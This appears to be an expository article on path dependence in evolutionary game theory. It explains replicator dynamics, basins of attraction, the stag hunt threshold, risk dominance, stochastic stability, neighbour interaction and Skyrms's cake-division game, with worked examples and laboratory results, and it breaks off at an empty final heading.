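# Path dependence in evolutionary dynamics: how the initial mix of strategies and the initial risk decide which equilibrium or cycle a population reaches

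## How a starting point can decide where a population ends up

Evolutionary game theory studies how the share of a population following each strategy changes over time. A strategy is a way of behaving, such as driving on the left or paying into a common fund. Its payoff is what the people or animals that follow it gain from it, which is offspring in biology and money or standing in a human society. Strategies with high payoffs spread because their followers have more children or more imitators. But a strategy's payoff usually depends on how many others follow it, so payoffs change as strategies spread. With this feedback, a population in many games can settle at more than one mix of strategies, and which one it reaches depends on the mix it started with.

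Suppose two towns of traders differ only in how many traders carry silver on the first day, 45% in the first town and 35% in the second. The rest carry shells. Traders meet in random pairs. If both carry silver, they trade and each gains 3. If both carry shells, they trade and each gains 2, because some of the shells break. If they carry different money, they don't trade and neither gains anything. Occasionally a trader notices that someone else is doing better and copies them. Eventually everyone in the first town carries silver and everyone in the second carries shells, so traders in the second town permanently earn a third less.

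### The replicator equation

The standard rule for how the shares move is the replicator equation: a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a survey of the mathematics, write it in the form

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (payoff of strategy i − average payoff),

where xᵢ is the share of the population that follows strategy i and dxᵢ/dt is the speed at which that share changes.

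Here is one step of the rule, worked out for the first town. A silver carrier meets another silver carrier 45% of the time, so earns 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 per meeting on average. A shell carrier earns 2 × 0.55 = 1.10. The town's average is 0.45 × 1.35 + 0.55 × 1.10 = 1.2125. Silver carriers earn 0.1375 more than that, so their share grows at a rate of 0.45 × 0.1375, or about 0.062 per unit of time, and reaches roughly 45.6% after a tenth of a unit. Silver carriers now earn slightly more than before and shell carriers slightly less, so the next step is bigger.

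In the second town, silver carriers earn 1.05 and shell carriers earn 1.30, so the silver share shrinks at a rate of about 0.057. The average payoff on the first day is 1.2125 in both towns, so average earnings alone cannot show which town is heading for silver.

With just two strategies, A and B, the equation shortens to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff of A − payoff of B),

where x is the share that follows A. The factor x(1 − x) is never negative, so the direction of change depends only on which strategy pays more. Silver pays 3x and shells pay 2(1 − x), and the two are equal at x = 0.4, a threshold that follows from the payoffs alone. The same factor brings change to a halt when one strategy is absent, since nobody is left to copy.

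Hofbauer and Sigmund find only three outcomes for two strategies, unless their payoffs are always equal. One strategy may do better at every mix and take over, the two may settle into a stable mixture, or each may do best when it is common. The third outcome is called bistability, and in it a population close to all A moves to all A, while one close to all B moves to all B. According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), bistability occurs when each strategy does better against itself than the other strategy does against it. Silver and shells easily meet this condition. If both strategies are present at the start, bistability is the only one of these outcomes in which the starting mix has a lasting effect.

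The equation applies equally well to genes and habits. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* derives it both from individuals who reproduce at a rate proportional to their fitness and from individuals who imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. The equation requires a very large population. *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (2014) derives a deterministic equation for a bistable game by letting the number of players grow without limit, which removes chance fluctuations. In a village of twenty traders, chance could easily move the population across the 40% mark.

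### Stability, basins and the boundary between them

A model's state is all the information needed to predict what happens next. For each town, the state is a single number, the share of traders who carry silver, so the possible states form a line from 0 to 1. An equilibrium is a state that stays the same unless something disturbs it. There are three equilibria on this line, at 0, 0.4 and 1.

The three equilibria respond differently to a small disturbance. Hofbauer and Sigmund divide stability into two requirements. A population that starts close enough to the equilibrium must stay close to it, and it must eventually converge to it. An equilibrium is usually called stable if it meets both, as all-silver does. If 5% of the traders there try shells, they earn 0.10 per meeting while the others earn 2.85, so they soon switch back. The equilibrium at 40% silver meets neither requirement, because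 a few extra silver carriers make silver the better choice and its share keeps rising.

That definition doesn't specify how small a disturbance must be. The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of all starting states that lead to it. Here the basin of all-shells is every share of silver carriers below 40%, and the basin of all-silver is every share above that. The basin boundary, or separatrix, is the single point between them. It is a critical starting state, where the slightest change alters the outcome. Hofbauer and Sigmund use the term "invasion barrier" for the share that newcomers must exceed to take over. A strategy can therefore withstand small groups of newcomers but lose to a large one, as shell carrying does when silver carriers exceed 40% of the population.

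On a plane the boundary becomes more interesting. Suppose that buyers and sellers are separate groups, that buyers carry one kind of money, that sellers accept one kind, and that the payoffs are as before. The state is now a pair: the share x of buyers who carry silver and the share y of sellers who accept it. Each group responds to the other:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5y − 2) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(5x − 2).

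All-silver and all-shells are still stable equilibria. The middle equilibrium, with both shares at 40%, is a saddle, which attracts from some directions and repels in others. It is like a mountain pass, which a walker reaches by following the crest of the ridge downhill, but a step off the crest to either side leads down into a valley. The crest corresponds to the basin boundary, the curve of all states that lead into the saddle.

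For these payoffs the curve has an exact formula: it consists of the saddle and all pairs of unequal shares x and y for which x²(1 − x)³ = y²(1 − y)³. If half the buyers carry silver, slightly more than 30% of the sellers must accept it for the town to end up all silver. If 60% of the buyers carry silver, about 22% of the sellers is enough. So a town that starts with 60% of buyers and 25% of sellers on silver ends up all silver, while a town that starts with 60% and 20% ends up all shells. The share of buyers needed therefore depends on the share of sellers who accept silver.

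The geometry carries over to models with many more variables. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, describe a saddle that lies on the basin boundary, attracts whatever starts exactly on the boundary, and has one unstable direction, which points across it. A population that starts very near the boundary can drift towards the saddle and stay there long enough to appear settled before it moves to one side or the other. Exact formulas for the boundary are rare, so researchers usually compute it numerically. *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations* (2025) models cooperation together with the condition of the environment. It follows the path from each of many starting points and takes the fraction that reach a given equilibrium as the size of that equilibrium's basin.

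Some populations never settle at an equilibrium. They may approach a stable limit cycle, which is an isolated closed orbit that attracts nearby populations. Every start in its basin leads to the same orbit and affects only the population's timing on it. Neutral cycles form a continuous family of closed orbits, like the swings of a frictionless pendulum, and each population stays on the orbit where it starts. Populations near the equilibrium at the centre of these orbits stay near it but never converge to it, so it meets only half of the definition of stability. A heteroclinic cycle is a loop of saddles, and a population approaching it spends longer and longer near each saddle in turn. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, the replicator equation with three strategies allows neutral cycles and heteroclinic cycles but no limit cycles.

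### Three things that go by the name of path dependence

The two towns show how an outcome can depend on the starting state in a system without chance. *Path-Dependent vs. Ergodic Systems*, a short note, contrasts a metal arm hanging from a pin, which ends in the same position wherever it starts, with an arm on a perfectly flat table, which stays wherever someone left it. A bistable population falls between these two cases, because where it ends up depends only on which side of the boundary it starts on. It reaches the same outcome whether silver starts at 45% or 85%.

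Economists more often use "path dependence" to mean lock-in through early chance events. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. One side gets ahead by accident, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and everybody else follows. The formal version has two technologies and two types of customer who arrive in random order. Suppose one type values technology A at 4 more than B, the other values B at 4 more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. While neither technology leads by more than four adopters, customers follow their own taste and the lead moves like a running tally of coin tosses. Once A leads by five, even customers who prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by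 Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) argues that the winner need not be the more efficient technology and that ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily dislodge it.

A famous case is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Touch typing appeared late in the decade, and its teachers adapted it to that keyboard. Typists learned the layout that offices owned, offices bought the layout that typists knew, and by the mid-1890s the industry had standardised on QWERTY. David adds that this was the wrong system, but Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to the rival Dvorak keyboard. Their objection seriously weakens the case as proof of market failure. It does much less to weaken the idea that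 early accidents determined which keyboard won, since accidents can also decide between equally good designs.

In Arthur's model, every run starts from the same state, with no adopters on either side, and chance makes the outcomes differ. The two towns start from different states, and chance plays no role. Both cases involve basins of attraction. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, describes lock-in as a system's entry into such a basin, which it cannot leave without some outside force or shock.

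Hysteresis differs from these cases because outside conditions change. A parameter is changed and later restored, but the population does not return to its earlier state. In *Cooperation in changing environments*, Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013) simulated a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which defectors profit at the expense of cooperators, on random networks of 120,000 players who copied more successful neighbours. They raised the reward for exploiting a cooperator in tiny steps, letting the population settle after each one, and then lowered it again. Over much of the range, cooperation was lower on the way down than it had been at the same reward on the way up. This happened only after cooperators or defectors had shrunk to roughly 0.2% of the population. If the reward was lowered before then, cooperation returned through the same levels.

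The speed of an outside change can matter as well as its order. Equilibria and their basins move as conditions change. A population can follow a stable equilibrium that moves slowly, but if the equilibrium moves quickly, the basin boundary may pass the population before it has responded, leaving it in a different basin. Hastings and colleagues call this rate-induced tipping and note that systems that pass from one steady state to another have a definite critical rate.

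If the rules and payoffs stay fixed and nothing happens at random, a population's path depends only on its starting state. The replicator equation uses only the current shares and the payoffs, so history matters only through its effect on the current shares. Suppose a new mint pushed one town up to 45% silver last week, while another town fell to 45% when a ship unloaded a cargo of shells. From today, both towns will follow the same path.

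Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, would call this state dependence and reserve "path dependence" for processes in which the order of past events matters. David objects to equating path dependence with deterministic chaos, where tiny initial differences grow everywhere. That objection is fair, but it does not apply to bistable games, where a small difference changes the outcome only if the two starting points lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Two towns that start at 45% and 45.1% are on the same side, so they end up in the same place.

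Page's distinction also helps explain results that seem to depend on a population's history. In the network simulations, the state includes which players cooperate and who their neighbours are, so two populations with the same share of cooperators can be in different states. Page also raises a difficulty for the view that starting points matter for ever. If a process has finitely many states and unchanging rules, and chance can eventually carry it from any state to any other, then its long-run distribution of outcomes is the same from every start. Occasional random experimentation would therefore, in principle, erase the difference between the two towns. Page concedes that this can take so long that the prediction is meaningless, and in a large population with a wide basin it generally does.

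### When the risk moves too

The buyers and sellers showed a threshold turning into a curve. The same thing happens when the second moving quantity is not a strategy at all. In a collective-risk game, everyone in a group may lose their endowment unless enough members contribute. The risk, r, is the probability of losing everything when the group misses its target. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, write the advantage of contributing as

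(chance that one's own contribution is the decisive one) × r × b − c,

where b is the endowment and c the cost of contributing. The chance of being decisive depends on the share of contributors, x. It is tiny when almost nobody contributes, because the group will fail anyway.

The lower the risk of disaster, the larger the share of contributors needed to make contributing worthwhile. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) simulate groups of eight with a target of five contributors, an endowment of 2 and a cost of at most 0.3. When the cost is 0.3 and disaster is certain (r = 1), contributing becomes worthwhile once about 36% of the population contributes. At a risk of 0.7, it takes about 42%. At a risk of 0.5, no share is enough, because the expected saving is less than the cost even at the best possible mix.

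When the risk r is fixed, the outcome depends on whether the initial share of contributors x is above or below a threshold set by r. Liu and colleagues let the risk respond to behaviour, so that it rises when many people free-ride and falls when many contribute. The state is then the pair (x, r), and the boundary between outcomes is a curve in the plane, which differs from the curve on which contributing breaks even. For example, in a population with 45% contributors and a risk of 0.6, contributing does not quite pay, so the share of contributors begins to fall. If free-riders push the risk up quickly enough, contributing becomes worthwhile before the share has dropped far, and the population recovers. If the risk climbs slowly, contribution can collapse from the same starting point. Whether 45% is enough therefore depends on the initial risk and on how fast the risk and the share of contributors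 change.

In the model of Liu and colleagues, populations with the same parameters can reach different outcomes depending on their starting levels of cooperation and risk. Some end up with no contributors and maximum risk, while others sustain cooperation, which is steady or oscillates depending on the parameters. Wang and colleagues also let the cost of contributing change, so the outcome depends jointly on the starting levels of cooperation, risk and cost, and the boundary between starting points that lead to different outcomes is a surface in three dimensions.

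## The stag hunt: one threshold between two outcomes

In the stag hunt, the outcome that pays more has the smaller basin, unlike in the silver and shell towns, where it had the larger one. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to his post, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In the two-player version, hunters who both go after the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

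Whether everyone hunts stag or everyone hunts hares, nobody gains by switching to the other, so both are equilibria. Everyone's payoff is a third higher in the stag equilibrium.

### Deriving the threshold

Let a be the payoff of the first strategy when it meets itself and b its payoff when it meets the second strategy. Let c be the payoff of the second strategy when it meets the first, and d its payoff when it meets itself. If a share x of the population follows the first strategy and people meet at random, then

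payoff of the first strategy = ax + b(1 − x),

payoff of the second strategy = cx + d(1 − x).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of the first strategy:

(a − c)x − (d − b)(1 − x).

The difference a − c is what a player loses by breaking ranks when everyone else follows the first strategy. The difference d − b is what a player loses by breaking ranks when everyone else follows the second. If both are positive, the game is bistable, and the advantage is zero at exactly one share:

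x* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

With this threshold, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × ((a − c) + (d − b)) × (x − x*).

When both strategies are present, everything before the last factor is positive, so the first strategy's share grows if it is above x* and shrinks if it is below.

For the hunters, a = 4, b = 0 and c = d = 3. A hunter who switches alone loses 1 if the others hunt stag and 3 if the others hunt hares, so x* = 3/(1 + 3) = 3/4. Stag hunting spreads only if more than three quarters of the population already hunts stag. At 80%, stag hunters earn 3.2 on average, more than the hare hunters' 3. At 70% they earn 2.8, and stag hunting dies out even though most of the population started out doing it.

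Near the threshold, the payoffs are almost equal and change is slow. A population that starts with 76% stag hunters takes about 7.3 units of time to reach 99%, and one that starts with 75.1% takes about 10.4.

The threshold depends only on what a hunter loses by switching alone, either from stag when everyone else hunts stag or from hare when everyone else hunts hare. If hares are worth h instead of 3, the threshold is h/4. At h = 1, stag hunting spreads once more than a quarter of the population hunts stag. At h = 3.9, it takes more than 97.5%, although a population of stag hunters would still be better off than a population of hare hunters. The gain from everyone switching together has no direct effect on the threshold, because nobody in the model can decide for everyone.

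### Risk dominance and the larger basin

Game theorists have two names for the ways in which one equilibrium can beat another. All-stag is payoff-dominant, because it pays everyone more. All-hare is risk-dominant, a term that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, a survey of this literature, defines a risk-dominant strategy as the best reply to an opponent who plays both strategies with equal probability. Against such an opponent, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3. (This "risk" is uncertainty about what the other player will do. It has nothing to do with r, the probability of disaster in the collective-risk game.)

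The risk-dominant strategy always has the larger basin. Against an opponent who plays both strategies equally often, the first strategy earns (a + b)/2 and the second earns (c + d)/2, so the first is risk-dominant if a + b > c + d. Rearranged, this is a − c > d − b, which is the condition for x* to be less than one half. Since the basin of the first strategy runs from x* to 1, it then covers more than half of all possible shares. In the stag hunt, the basin of all-hare covers three quarters of the line and the basin of all-stag covers one quarter. In the trading towns, silver was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

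With two strategies in one large population, the boundary is at the same x* under any rule that makes the strategy with the higher payoff more common, so the result doesn't depend on the replicator equation. With three or more strategies, the boundaries can also depend on the learning rule.

If starting shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1, three quarters of populations would end up hunting hares. But people don't choose their first move at random, and they may expect others to see that stag pays more, so the basin sizes are not the odds of reaching each outcome. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, which combines data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one, finds that people hunt stag more often when its basin is larger. However, risk dominance, which here means having a basin larger than one half, was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority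 to choose stag.

### What laboratory groups do

A cleaner test of the theory is to put groups on both sides of a boundary and see whether they separate. Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio did this in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure* (1997), using what economists now call the continental divide game. Seven players each choose a whole number from 1 to 14, and each player's pay depends on their own number and the group's median. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose 3, which pays each player 60 cents a round, or for everyone to choose 12, which pays $1.12. The best reply is a lower number when the median is 7 and a higher one when it is 8, so the boundary lies in the middle of the scale, where an uncertain player might well begin.

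The experimenters used fictitious play, a learning rule under which players respond to the average of what others have done so far, to predict the boundary between the two outcomes. Behaviour diverged at that boundary, as predicted. All groups had the same instructions and pay table, but small differences in their opening choices decided which equilibrium they reached. Van Huyck and colleagues describe striking coordination failures that grew out of small historical accidents.

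Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) went back to the stag hunt and asked whether the strength of the incentives matters when the threshold stays put. Groups of eight played for 75 rounds in changing pairs. In all three versions of the game, joint stag hunters earned 45 and a lone stag hunter earned 0. Only the hare payoffs differed:

| Hare's payoff against stag | Hare's payoff against hare | Threshold for stag | Hare's advantage at 60% stag |
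|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 80% | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 80% | 5 |
| 42 | 12 | 80% | 3 |

When the premium for choosing the better reply was larger, players followed the incentives more closely, reacted more to what had happened before, and settled on hare more often. A theory based only on basins would predict the same result from the same start in every version, because the basins are identical.

In the table, hare's payoff varies by 5 in the first version, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, so hare was safest where the premium was largest. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates the two effects. A larger premium did not change how often people chose each strategy when the relative spread of the payoffs was held constant. Making hare relatively safer, with the premium fixed, sharply increased hare hunting. The follow-up did confirm that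 a larger premium makes players more responsive to history. So the premium seems to affect how closely a group follows the dynamics from its starting point, while the safety of hare affects which strategy people choose to begin with.

### The same payoffs with one population and with two

Who meets whom can determine whether a population's starting point matters, even if the payoffs never change. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this with Hawk-Dove, a game about fighting over a resource. In their version, two Hawks get 0 each and two Doves get 9 each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 15 and the Dove gets 3.

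With Hawk as the first strategy in the threshold formula, a − c = −3 and d − b = −6, which gives x* = 2/3. Both differences are negative this time, so a player does better with the opposite of its opponent's strategy, and the arrows on the line now point toward x*. The share of Hawks rises when it is below 2/3 and falls when it is above. In a single population, every mixed start therefore leads to two-thirds Hawks, and the initial mix has no lasting effect.

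If the players are split into two groups and meet only members of the other group, the state is a pair of Hawk shares, one for each group. The point where both shares are 2/3 becomes a saddle, and the two stable equilibria each have one group all Hawk and the other all Dove. Under the replicator equation, the basin boundary is the diagonal where the two shares are equal, so the group that starts with the larger share of Hawks becomes all Hawk.

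The experimenters ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods, during which students could change their action as often as they liked and saw their earnings update in real time. In half the periods each student played against all the others, and in the other half only against the other group. The instructions mentioned both arrangements but did not specify which one was in force.

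With one population, the share of Hawks reached about 2/3 within seconds and stayed there. The groups drifted apart when there were two populations. By the end of a period, the more hawkish group had on average 60 percentage points more Hawks than the other, compared with 23 percentage points under one-population matching, where chance alone should produce about 21. The separation was still incomplete after two minutes, but its size is remarkable because one group was heading for a payoff of 3 points and the other for 15.

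To test how the initial mix of actions affected the outcome, the experimenters had the software assign everyone a random action at the beginning of each period. If they had only compared the end of each period with the end of the previous one, a group with more aggressive members would have looked like one with a more favourable history.

Some random starts put one group above 2/3 Hawks and the other below. From these starts, the incentives push the groups further apart, and any rule that favours better-paid actions leads to the same equilibrium. The students returned to the previous period's outcome about 90% of the time when the incentives pushed towards it, but reached each equilibrium about equally often when the incentives pushed towards the other one. So a momentary random reshuffle substantially changed where the groups were two minutes later.

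When both groups started above 2/3, or both below, Oprea and colleagues found no detectable effect of which side of the diagonal they started on. The students mostly returned to the outcome of the previous period. The experiment therefore supports the replicator equation's predictions in the regions where the incentives are unambiguous, but not the exact boundary it predicts through the rest of the square. The previous period could still influence the students because the software could reset their actions but not their memories, so the current shares did not fully describe the state of the population.

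### Rare mistakes and the very long run

Everything so far assumes that a population on one side of a threshold stays there. Page raised a difficulty with lasting effects of the start, which is that chance may eventually carry a process from any state to any other. The difficulty is much sharper in coordination games, because theorists have worked out where chance carries the population. In their models, people usually respond sensibly to what others do, but occasionally someone makes a mistake or tries something new, and these mistakes and experiments never stop. Foster and Young introduced this approach in 1990. Mailath, Kandori and Rob used it to choose between equilibria in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), as did Young in the same year.

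Suppose 100 hunters choose between stag and hare every morning. Each makes the choice that would have had the higher payoff against what the other 99 did the day before, but with a small probability ε does the opposite. At first, everyone hunts stag. If 24 hunters hunt hare by mistake on the same day, everyone goes back to stag the next morning. If 25 do, each remaining stag hunter has seen only 74 stag hunters among the other 99, so stag has a payoff of 2.99 and hare 3, and stag hunting collapses.

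A village that hunts hares is much harder to change, because stag hunting sustains itself only after 76 villagers make mistakes on the same day. That is about three quarters of the population, compared with about a quarter for a village that hunts stags.

When mistakes are rare, the probability of the 25 simultaneous mistakes needed to leave all-stag is roughly proportional to ε²⁵, and the probability of the 76 needed to leave all-hare is roughly proportional to ε⁷⁶. If mistakes become ten times rarer, leaving all-stag becomes about 10²⁵ times less likely and leaving all-hare about 10⁷⁶ times less likely. As ε approaches zero, the long-run share of days on which the village hunts stag also approaches zero, even if the village began with 100 stag hunters.

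An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare. With two strategies and a large enough population, only the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable, because its larger basin takes more mistakes to leave. Young's version gives the same result for players who come from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and respond to a small sample of past encounters.

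This is a serious objection to the idea that the start decides the outcome. If it holds, the start is irrelevant in the long run even though the threshold and both basins exist, and the hunters will spend nearly all their time hunting hares, the worse outcome for them.

### How long the long run takes

That argument relies on unlimited time. If each hunter makes a mistake on 5% of days, which is not rare, a village of 20 stag hunters needs 5 mistakes on one day to switch to hares, and that happens after about 390 days on average. A village of 40 needs 10 mistakes and waits about 130 years. The village of 100 waits about 150 million years. A village of 20 hare hunters would need around 450 trillion years to switch to stag hunting by mistake.

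The waits grow exponentially because every four additional hunters require one more mistake on the same day. Weidenholzer gives a general result for a population of N in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else: the expected wait for the risk-dominant equilibrium is on the order of (1/ε)^((N − 1)q*), where q* is the share of risk-dominant players needed to make that strategy worthwhile. For hare, q* is 1/4.

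Mailath and colleagues recognised this problem and illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard, which has so many users that independent experiments are very unlikely to dislodge it within a reasonable time. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, likewise concluded that historical factors largely determine play in large populations with uniform matching. For a village of 20, the long-run argument gives a useful prediction for the next year or two. For a town of thousands that mixes freely, the side of the threshold where the town starts is by far the better guide. A committed minority that kept making the less rewarding choice every day could shorten the wait, because the change wouldn't depend on enough people happening to make mistakes on the same day.

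The long-run result is also more fragile than the proof suggests, because the count of 25 against 76 assumes that hunters are equally prone to mistakes in both equilibria. Bergin and Lipman objected that people may well experiment more when they are dissatisfied. Weidenholzer gives an example with 101 players in which it takes 40 mistakes to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium and 60 to leave it. If mistakes in the payoff-dominant equilibrium have probability ε² instead of ε, the 40 mistakes become as unlikely as 80 ordinary ones, and the payoff-dominant equilibrium becomes the long-run outcome. The gap is wider for the hunters, so the difference in mistake rates would have to be larger. If contented stag hunters made mistakes with probability ε⁴, leaving all-stag would be as unlikely as 100 ordinary mistakes, and stag would be the long-run outcome.

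Kim and Wong found that adding a third strategy can reverse the long-run prediction, even if that strategy does worse than both stag and hare against every opponent and nobody would choose it on purpose. The added strategy must hurt hare hunters who meet it much more than it hurts stag hunters. If the damage is large enough, one person who plays it by mistake makes stag the best reply for everyone else. A single mistake is then enough to move the population from all-hare to all-stag, while the return still takes many mistakes in a large population. These examples give a reason to doubt which outcome is the long-run one, in addition to the doubt that the waiting times raise about whether it will arrive.

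### When hunters meet only their neighbours

The waits are enormous because the model assumes that everyone meets everyone. Ellison showed that they can be much shorter when people interact with only a few neighbours. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle and each hunts only with the two people beside them. A stag hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour and one hare-hunting neighbour earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2 on average, but would earn 3 by hunting hares.

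Suppose two neighbouring hunters both go after hares by mistake. Each now has a hare hunter on one side, so both stick with hares. The stag hunters on either side of the pair also have a hare hunter next to them, so they switch the next morning. The group of hare hunters keeps growing this way by two a day and covers the whole circle in 49 days, without any further mistakes. With random mixing, the same village would have kept hunting stag for about 150 million years.

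In Weidenholzer's general version, each player has k neighbours on either side, and a cluster of k players can be enough to start the spread. The expected wait is of the order of (1/ε)^k, regardless of population size. Leaving the risk-dominant equilibrium remains hard, because it takes at least one mistake for roughly every k + 1 players around the circle. This also answers the objection about uneven mistakes when the population is large. Even if some mistakes are much rarer than others, reaching the risk-dominant equilibrium takes a small, fixed number of mistakes, while the number needed to leave it grows with the population.

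On the circle, a village with 98 stag hunters and two adjacent hare hunters is therefore already in the basin of all-hare, so the three-quarters threshold no longer applies. As in the network simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, the state has to include each player's position. Without mistakes, the starting point still decides the outcome, but the basin of all-stag is so small that ordinary mistakes soon push the population out of it.

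Seven years later, Ellison (2000) identified a more general reason why some transitions are quick. Evolution is faster when it can proceed by small steps, with resting places between them. Weidenholzer repeats Ellison's example of a mouse that evolves into a bat through two mutations. If a mouse with only a flap of skin can survive, the second mutation can come much later than the first; otherwise, both have to occur together. The freely mixing hunters have no resting place between all-stag and all-hare, so all 25 mistakes have to happen together.

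Experiments in which people play with their neighbours are qualitatively consistent with this theory. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), people repeatedly played a three-player game with one payoff-dominant and one risk-dominant equilibrium. Those in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who played the same game with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, found that the number of neighbours on the circle made no difference to people's choices in the long run. But with the same number of neighbours, players on a lattice chose the payoff-dominant strategy even less often than players on a circle.

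## Dividing a cake: how much of the space of starting points leads to fair shares

The stag hunt has two strategies, so its starting states lie on a line and the size of a basin is a length. In a game with three strategies, the starting states fill a triangle, and basins are measured by area. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measured such areas to try to explain why people tend to split things equally.

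In the cake-division game, two people each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, both get what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. Alexander and Skyrms (1999) point out in *Bargaining with Neighbors* that people always split the cake equally in laboratory versions of the game. Self-interest alone doesn't explain this, because if one player demands 2/3 and the other 1/3, neither can gain by changing their own demand.

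### Two stable outcomes and a saddle

Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, allows three demands: 1/3 (modest), 1/2 (fair) and 2/3 (greedy). Let m, f and g be the shares of the population that make them. If people meet at random, their average payoffs are

modest: 1/3,

fair: (1 − g)/2,

greedy: 2m/3.

Modest players always get their third. Fair players get their half unless they meet someone greedy, and greedy players get a share only when they meet someone modest.

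If everyone is fair, everyone earns 1/2. A modest newcomer would earn 1/3 and a greedy one nothing, so this equilibrium is stable. The other stable outcome has no fair players. Half the population is modest and half is greedy, because the two types earn the same when 2m/3 = 1/3, where m is the modest share of the population. If greedy players become more common, they meet each other more often and their payoff falls. A few fair newcomers would earn only 1/4, because half the people they meet are greedy. Everyone earns 1/3, so on average a third of the cake is wasted.

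All three strategies earn the same only at the saddle, where g = 1/3 and m = 1/2, which leaves f = 1/6. Skyrms calculates that small disturbances shrink at a rate of about 0.147 in one direction and grow at a rate of about 0.063 in another.

The payoffs also show what drives a population to one side or the other. Fair players gain ground on modest ones whenever fewer than a third of the population is greedy. Greedy players gain ground on modest ones whenever more than half is modest. Suppose that two populations each start with equal numbers of modest and greedy players, but one has 20% fair players and the other 15%. Under the replicator equation, the percentages of modest, fair and greedy players change as follows:

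| Time | Starting with 20% fair | Starting with 15% fair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 20, 40 | 42.5, 15, 42.5 |
| 8 | 46, 21, 33 | 48, 13, 39 |
| 16 | 47, 23, 29 | 50, 11, 39 |
| 24 | 46, 29, 24 | 51, 9, 41 |
| 32 | 41, 43, 16 | 51, 6, 43 |
| 40 | 26, 70, 4 | 51, 4, 45 |

At first, greedy players do badly in both populations and modest players replace them. In the population with 20% fair players, the greedy share drops below a third before modest players reach half, and from then on fair players do best. In the other population, modest players reach half while 39% are still greedy, which is enough modest players for greedy players to do well but too many greedy players for fair players to do so.

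With equal numbers of modest and greedy players, the boundary is just under 18% fair players. It is lower when most of the others are modest and never rises above about 19%, so under the replicator equation a population that starts with one fifth fair players always ends up all fair. Skyrms proves that a population that starts with more than 70% fair players ends up all fair under any rule that makes the best-paid strategy grow, not just the replicator equation.

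### How much of the triangle leads to fairness

With three possible demands, about 72% of the triangle lies on the fair side of the boundary. Alexander and Skyrms also let players divide ten dimes, with any whole number as a demand. This adds more unfair outcomes, in which some players demand a modest share d and the rest demand 1 − d. Modest players always earn d, while greedy players earn 1 − d when they meet a modest player and nothing otherwise. The two groups do equally well when modest players make up a fraction d/(1 − d) of the population. For example, two thirds of a population may demand four dimes while one third demands six.

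From 100,000 random starts, enough to make sampling error negligible, Alexander and Skyrms got these results:

| Long-run demands | Number of starts |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| 4 and 6 | 27,469 |
| 3 and 7 | 8,801 |
| 2 and 8 | 1,483 |
| 1 and 9 | 38 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 |

Between 57% and 63% of starts led to fair division, depending on how finely the money was divided. The other outcomes involved unequal demands, and the further an outcome was from an equal split, the fewer starts led to it. With ten dimes, about 90% of populations ended up at an equal split or within one dime of it, so outcomes that waste most of the money are very rare.

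Skyrms gets a much stronger result when people don't meet at random. Suppose the chance of meeting someone with one's own strategy rises from x to x + e(1 − x), where x is that strategy's share of the population and e measures how strongly like meets like. At e = 0.2, greedy players meet each other more often, so the stable mixture without fair players shifts to 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy. A rare fair newcomer meets another fair player 20% of the time and a modest one half the time, and earns 0.35. Everyone else earns 1/3, so fairness spreads. With three demands, this happens whenever e is greater than 1/6. At e = 0.2, Skyrms finds that every population that starts with any fair players ends up entirely fair.

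### Is a large basin a likely outcome?

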